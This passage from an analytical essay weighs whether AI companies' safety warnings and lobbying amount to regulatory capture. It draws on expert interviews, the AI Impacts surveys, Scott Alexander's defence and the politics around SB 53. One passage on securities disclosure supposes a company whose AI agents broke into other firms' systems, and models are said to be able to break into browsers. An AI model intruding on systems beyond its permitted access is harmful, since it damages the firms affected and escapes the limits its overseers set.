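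Comments are also only the public part of the process. In 13 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts named direct advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners. In nine, they named companies' control over what information they release. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, a difference that public comments would not reveal.

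Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how safety work can lead officials to rely on companies. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that technology can reduce the burden of the law on a company. It can do this by helping the company avoid existing rules. In 2018, for example, Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops, and Google argued that neither side could see the other's personal data. Technology can also help a company influence future rules, and Yew and Judge put safety tests in this category.

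Developers present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which suggests that officials can trust the companies' voluntary commitments. They also describe the science of testing as too young for detailed laws. OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" in 2023, and Amodei gave the same reason in 2024 when he advised California not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Both claims support leaving developers in charge for a while longer, and spending more on research on testing strengthens both.

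The two points do not strictly contradict each other, since the best available test may still be too crude to write into a statute. But a company that makes both should say what the tests would have to achieve before it would accept a law. Otherwise it could keep calling the science "nascent" for as long as doing so served its interests.

Yew and Judge's argument concerns the political effects that safety tests can have. They do not claim that the tests are useless, or identify a regulator who gave up a binding rule because of a company's tests. Later events only partly fit their argument. California's SB 53 left the choice of tests largely to developers. But Anthropic asked in 2025 for compulsory tests if the evidence showed critical risks, and OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national rules by September 2026. Those requests are hard to explain as part of a strategy to keep everything voluntary.

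### Worse for the public than what?

The third premise depends on what the public interest is, and the experts gave many answers. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews wanted regulation to prevent harm from AI, but Wei and colleagues counted 14 goals in all, including innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty. A rule that serves one of these goals can easily damage another. Someone who cares mostly about innovation and someone who cares mostly about safety could therefore disagree about whether the same law was captured.

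Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured. A majority feared that industry influence would make regulation too weak or prevent it altogether, which is the opposite of what David Sacks and Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of wanting. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One thought developers had no reason to keep competitors out when their products did not yet make money. The other, an economist, said the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs a billion dollars, presumably because the cost already keeps most rivals out.

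The first of these reasons has weakened since early 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI now have billions of dollars in revenue to protect, so a barrier would be worth more to them. The second reason still holds for the largest models, but it does not help an open-model publisher, a university or a start-up that builds on other people's models. The 2023 proposals on open release might have hurt all of them.

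A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may have a different motive. They may want a law that codifies what they already do, because it costs them little and makes their competitors do the same. This describes SB 53 fairly well. Yet if the practice is good, the public gains when every large developer has to follow it. The staffer's point explains why a company might support such a law, but does not settle whether the law is bad.

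Critics also have to say what they are comparing a law with. Sacks needs to show that SB 53 is more harmful than having no law, while someone who thinks Anthropic watered down regulation needs to compare SB 53 with SB 1047.

Failed requests do not count as capture either. A federal law that overrode state rules without replacing them would be a good example of corrosive capture, but Congress has not passed one, so the companies' requests for it are evidence only of what they wanted.

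### When does influence become a cause?

Researchers disagree about how much public comments change regulation. According to the review by Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later studies with more data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, did affect final rules. In a recent study of 854 federal rules, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. He thinks agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court. So an official document that cites a company's evidence may not show that the evidence changed anything.

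Tran and colleagues could not test the effect of the AI comments, because many of the consultations have not led to a regulation. Their finding describes the evidence officials received, and neither confirms nor rules out that the comments influenced the outcome.

An example in Yew and Judge shows how easy it is to skip this step. In 2021, Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final Act exempts much of it. Yew and Judge write that the exemption "was ultimately granted", which suggests that Google's request mattered. It may have, but the exemption also helps universities and volunteer programmers, and lawmakers could have wanted to protect them even if Google hadn't asked.

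Among the rules in the earlier cases, President Trump's June 2026 order on early testing of new models probably has the best evidence that a developer's warning caused it. His administration had dismissed such warnings, but it issued the order within two months of Anthropic's warning about Mythos, and Anthropic said it had worked closely with officials on the order. The first, second and fourth premises look plausible here.

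The third does not. The voluntary reviews gave officials an earlier look at powerful models, so the public was probably better off with the order, even if companies should have less say in who gets early access.

Supporters of SB 1047 can argue that the public lost a useful safeguard when the bill was vetoed, but the companies' letters were only one of several possible reasons for the veto. Drafts or officials' emails might settle whether the companies influenced the outcome, since they could show who asked for a change and when an official accepted it.

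### Scott Alexander's defence

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects every version of the theory that the warnings are a corporate plot as "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the plots would be "incredibly dumb".

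For the first reason, he cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 72 per cent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Alexander says most respondents were academics with no company affiliation.

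In AI Impacts' previous survey, which had 2,778 respondents, between 38 and 51 per cent gave extinction or something equally bad a chance of at least 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. "Over half" is at the high end of that range, but even the low end is far too many people for the warnings to come from a conspiracy of a few companies. In the same survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

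The survey supports a weaker claim than the one Alexander makes. He says outsiders are *just as* concerned, but he gives figures only for the whole group, so readers cannot compare company researchers with the rest. Academics are also not completely independent. Companies' influence over universities, including through research funding and access to computers, came up in ten of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. It would be odd if most of that money made academics more afraid of the companies' products, but a critic who believes the warnings are a plot to capture regulation could say that the money is meant to do so.

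He also names people who gave something up. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing might have cost him $2 million. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026. A former employee who has lost money by speaking has little reason to promote the company's shares. Alexander slightly overstates his case when he writes that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton had just resigned from one.

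His example on the other side is Yann LeCun, who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If running an AI company were enough to make someone warn of catastrophe, LeCun would be warning of it too, though his business may reward a different message.

### What Amodei said before Anthropic existed

The second reason is stronger because it relies on dated records. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate about AI safety strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. OpenAI did not exist then and, according to Alexander, Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate.

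The same year, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that might eventually work with an international body. The proposal is recognisably an early version of Amodei's 2026 plan for pacing the frontier, so Amodei did not invent the idea to help Anthropic's share sale.

But in Hedley's account, which Alexander takes from the New Yorker, Greg Brockman kept asking how the idea would help OpenAI raise money and win. Brockman is still OpenAI's president and backs the political fund that campaigned against the sponsor of New York's safety bill. The anecdote therefore helps Amodei more than it helps the industry. It also shows why a company's motive is hard to describe, since two of its senior people wanted different things from the same proposal.

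The events of 2026 give some support to Alexander's argument that the plot would be foolish. Companies that spent the year describing their products as dangerous also faced an export-control order, a federal investigation, a lawsuit from California and demands for a ban on superintelligence, which a cautious lobbyist would be unlikely to plan. But companies misjudge politics fairly often, and such a strategy could have looked clever in 2023, when senators responded to Altman's warnings by asking for his advice.

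### Why sincerity does not settle who benefits

Regulatory capture can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a founder honestly believes that only careful companies should build powerful AI, and calls for licensing. The new agency has few experts, so it asks the three largest developers what counts as careful, and they describe their own procedures. A small laboratory with a different and perhaps safer method then fails to qualify, and the public loses both the competitor and its method.

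A think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that some companies may genuinely support regulation, but that others with more selfish goals can co-opt their position "accidentally or purposely". Commercial interest can also influence which sincere proposals a single company promotes. For example, a safety team might write ten proposals, and the policy team might spend its time on the two that customers and investors can tolerate.

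Whether this counts as capture depends on the definition. Carpenter and Moss require intent, so an honest mistake would not qualify. Wei and colleagues require only that industry influence leads to a policy that unjustly puts private interests first, which can happen even when the company is honest. The 2013 debate matters a lot for judging Amodei's character, but for a legislator deciding whether to copy his thresholds, it matters much more who would pay, who would be exempt and who would pick the evaluator.

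### Fear as a way to sell shares

Alexander also describes the charge that companies talk about danger to attract customers and investors. The reasoning is that a model capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The charge has some appeal because Anthropic went public only seven months after it warned about Mythos.

A warning that a new model can break into browsers is partly an advertisement, since it implies that the product is better than the competition, whereas a call for everyone to slow down is much less attractive to investors who are paying for growth. Amodei called for slower progress in September, about two months before Anthropic's listing, when the company had reason to avoid making its shares look less valuable.

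A cynic could reply that if all the leading companies slowed down together, Anthropic could spend less on training and keep its position, which some investors might like. But the cynic's theory would then explain both warnings that promise faster growth and warnings that threaten it, so it wouldn't predict much.

Warnings made near a stock market listing may also have a legal explanation. American securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks to the business, and a company that hides one can be sued when its share price falls. A company whose AI agents had broken into other firms' systems would have to consider carefully what to disclose, even if its executives had no interest in AI safety.

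A proper test would compare share prices after danger claims with prices after ordinary product announcements. That is difficult because the major developers have combined the two in the same launch, as OpenAI did with Astra, and because Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until November. For now, it is reasonable to suspect that the investor theory applies to some announcements, but it is a poor explanation of warnings from 2013.

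### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other harms?

Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, plagiarism and the use of water by data centres. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, and then said how worried they were about different risks.

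Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. People in every group cared more about the present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks.

Legislators, however, have a fixed number of hours, and a survey taken just after someone reads a headline cannot show whether a committee dropped a hearing on biased hiring software to hold one on biological weapons. California's record is mildly reassuring, since legislators there considered dozens of AI bills on other subjects while they argued over SB 1047. The danger may be greater in Congress, which passes so few AI laws that a single bill on catastrophic risk could take up most of the available attention.

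Companies can also distract officials without mentioning catastrophe. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the heavy focus on text and image generation let AI's uses in policing, surveillance and the military go ignored. If so, critics who watch only for talk of extinction may miss more ordinary distractions.

### The opposite complaint

Some of the people most afraid of AI think the companies' warnings are too weak. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent, according to Alexander. Critics like these think a company that talks about audits and a slower pace is understating the danger, and may use up political will that could have supported a halt.

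Some critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger to get regulation, while others, who have no product to sell, say Amodei is too calm about it. These complaints are hard to reconcile, but both could be true of different companies, or of one company that overstates what its latest model can do and understates where the technology is heading. Anyone who accuses Amodei of hysteria still has to account for the second complaint and for his rejection of a complete pause.

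The complaint about political will overlaps with the argument about safety tests. Yew and Judge compare company safety measures to backburning, which is lighting a small, controlled fire to stop a larger one. A voluntary audit could work this way if a legislator who has seen the White House accord concludes that someone is already dealing with the problem. OpenAI's pilot with outside evaluators, which the company measured against the accord rather than Altman's stronger pledge, may be an example.

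A modest rule can also make the next one easier to pass. Illinois, for example, included the audit requirement that California had dropped from SB 53. An international halt would need inspectors who can find out what a laboratory is training, and embedded evaluators are starting to learn how to do that. MIRI could accept this and still object that learning it will take too long.
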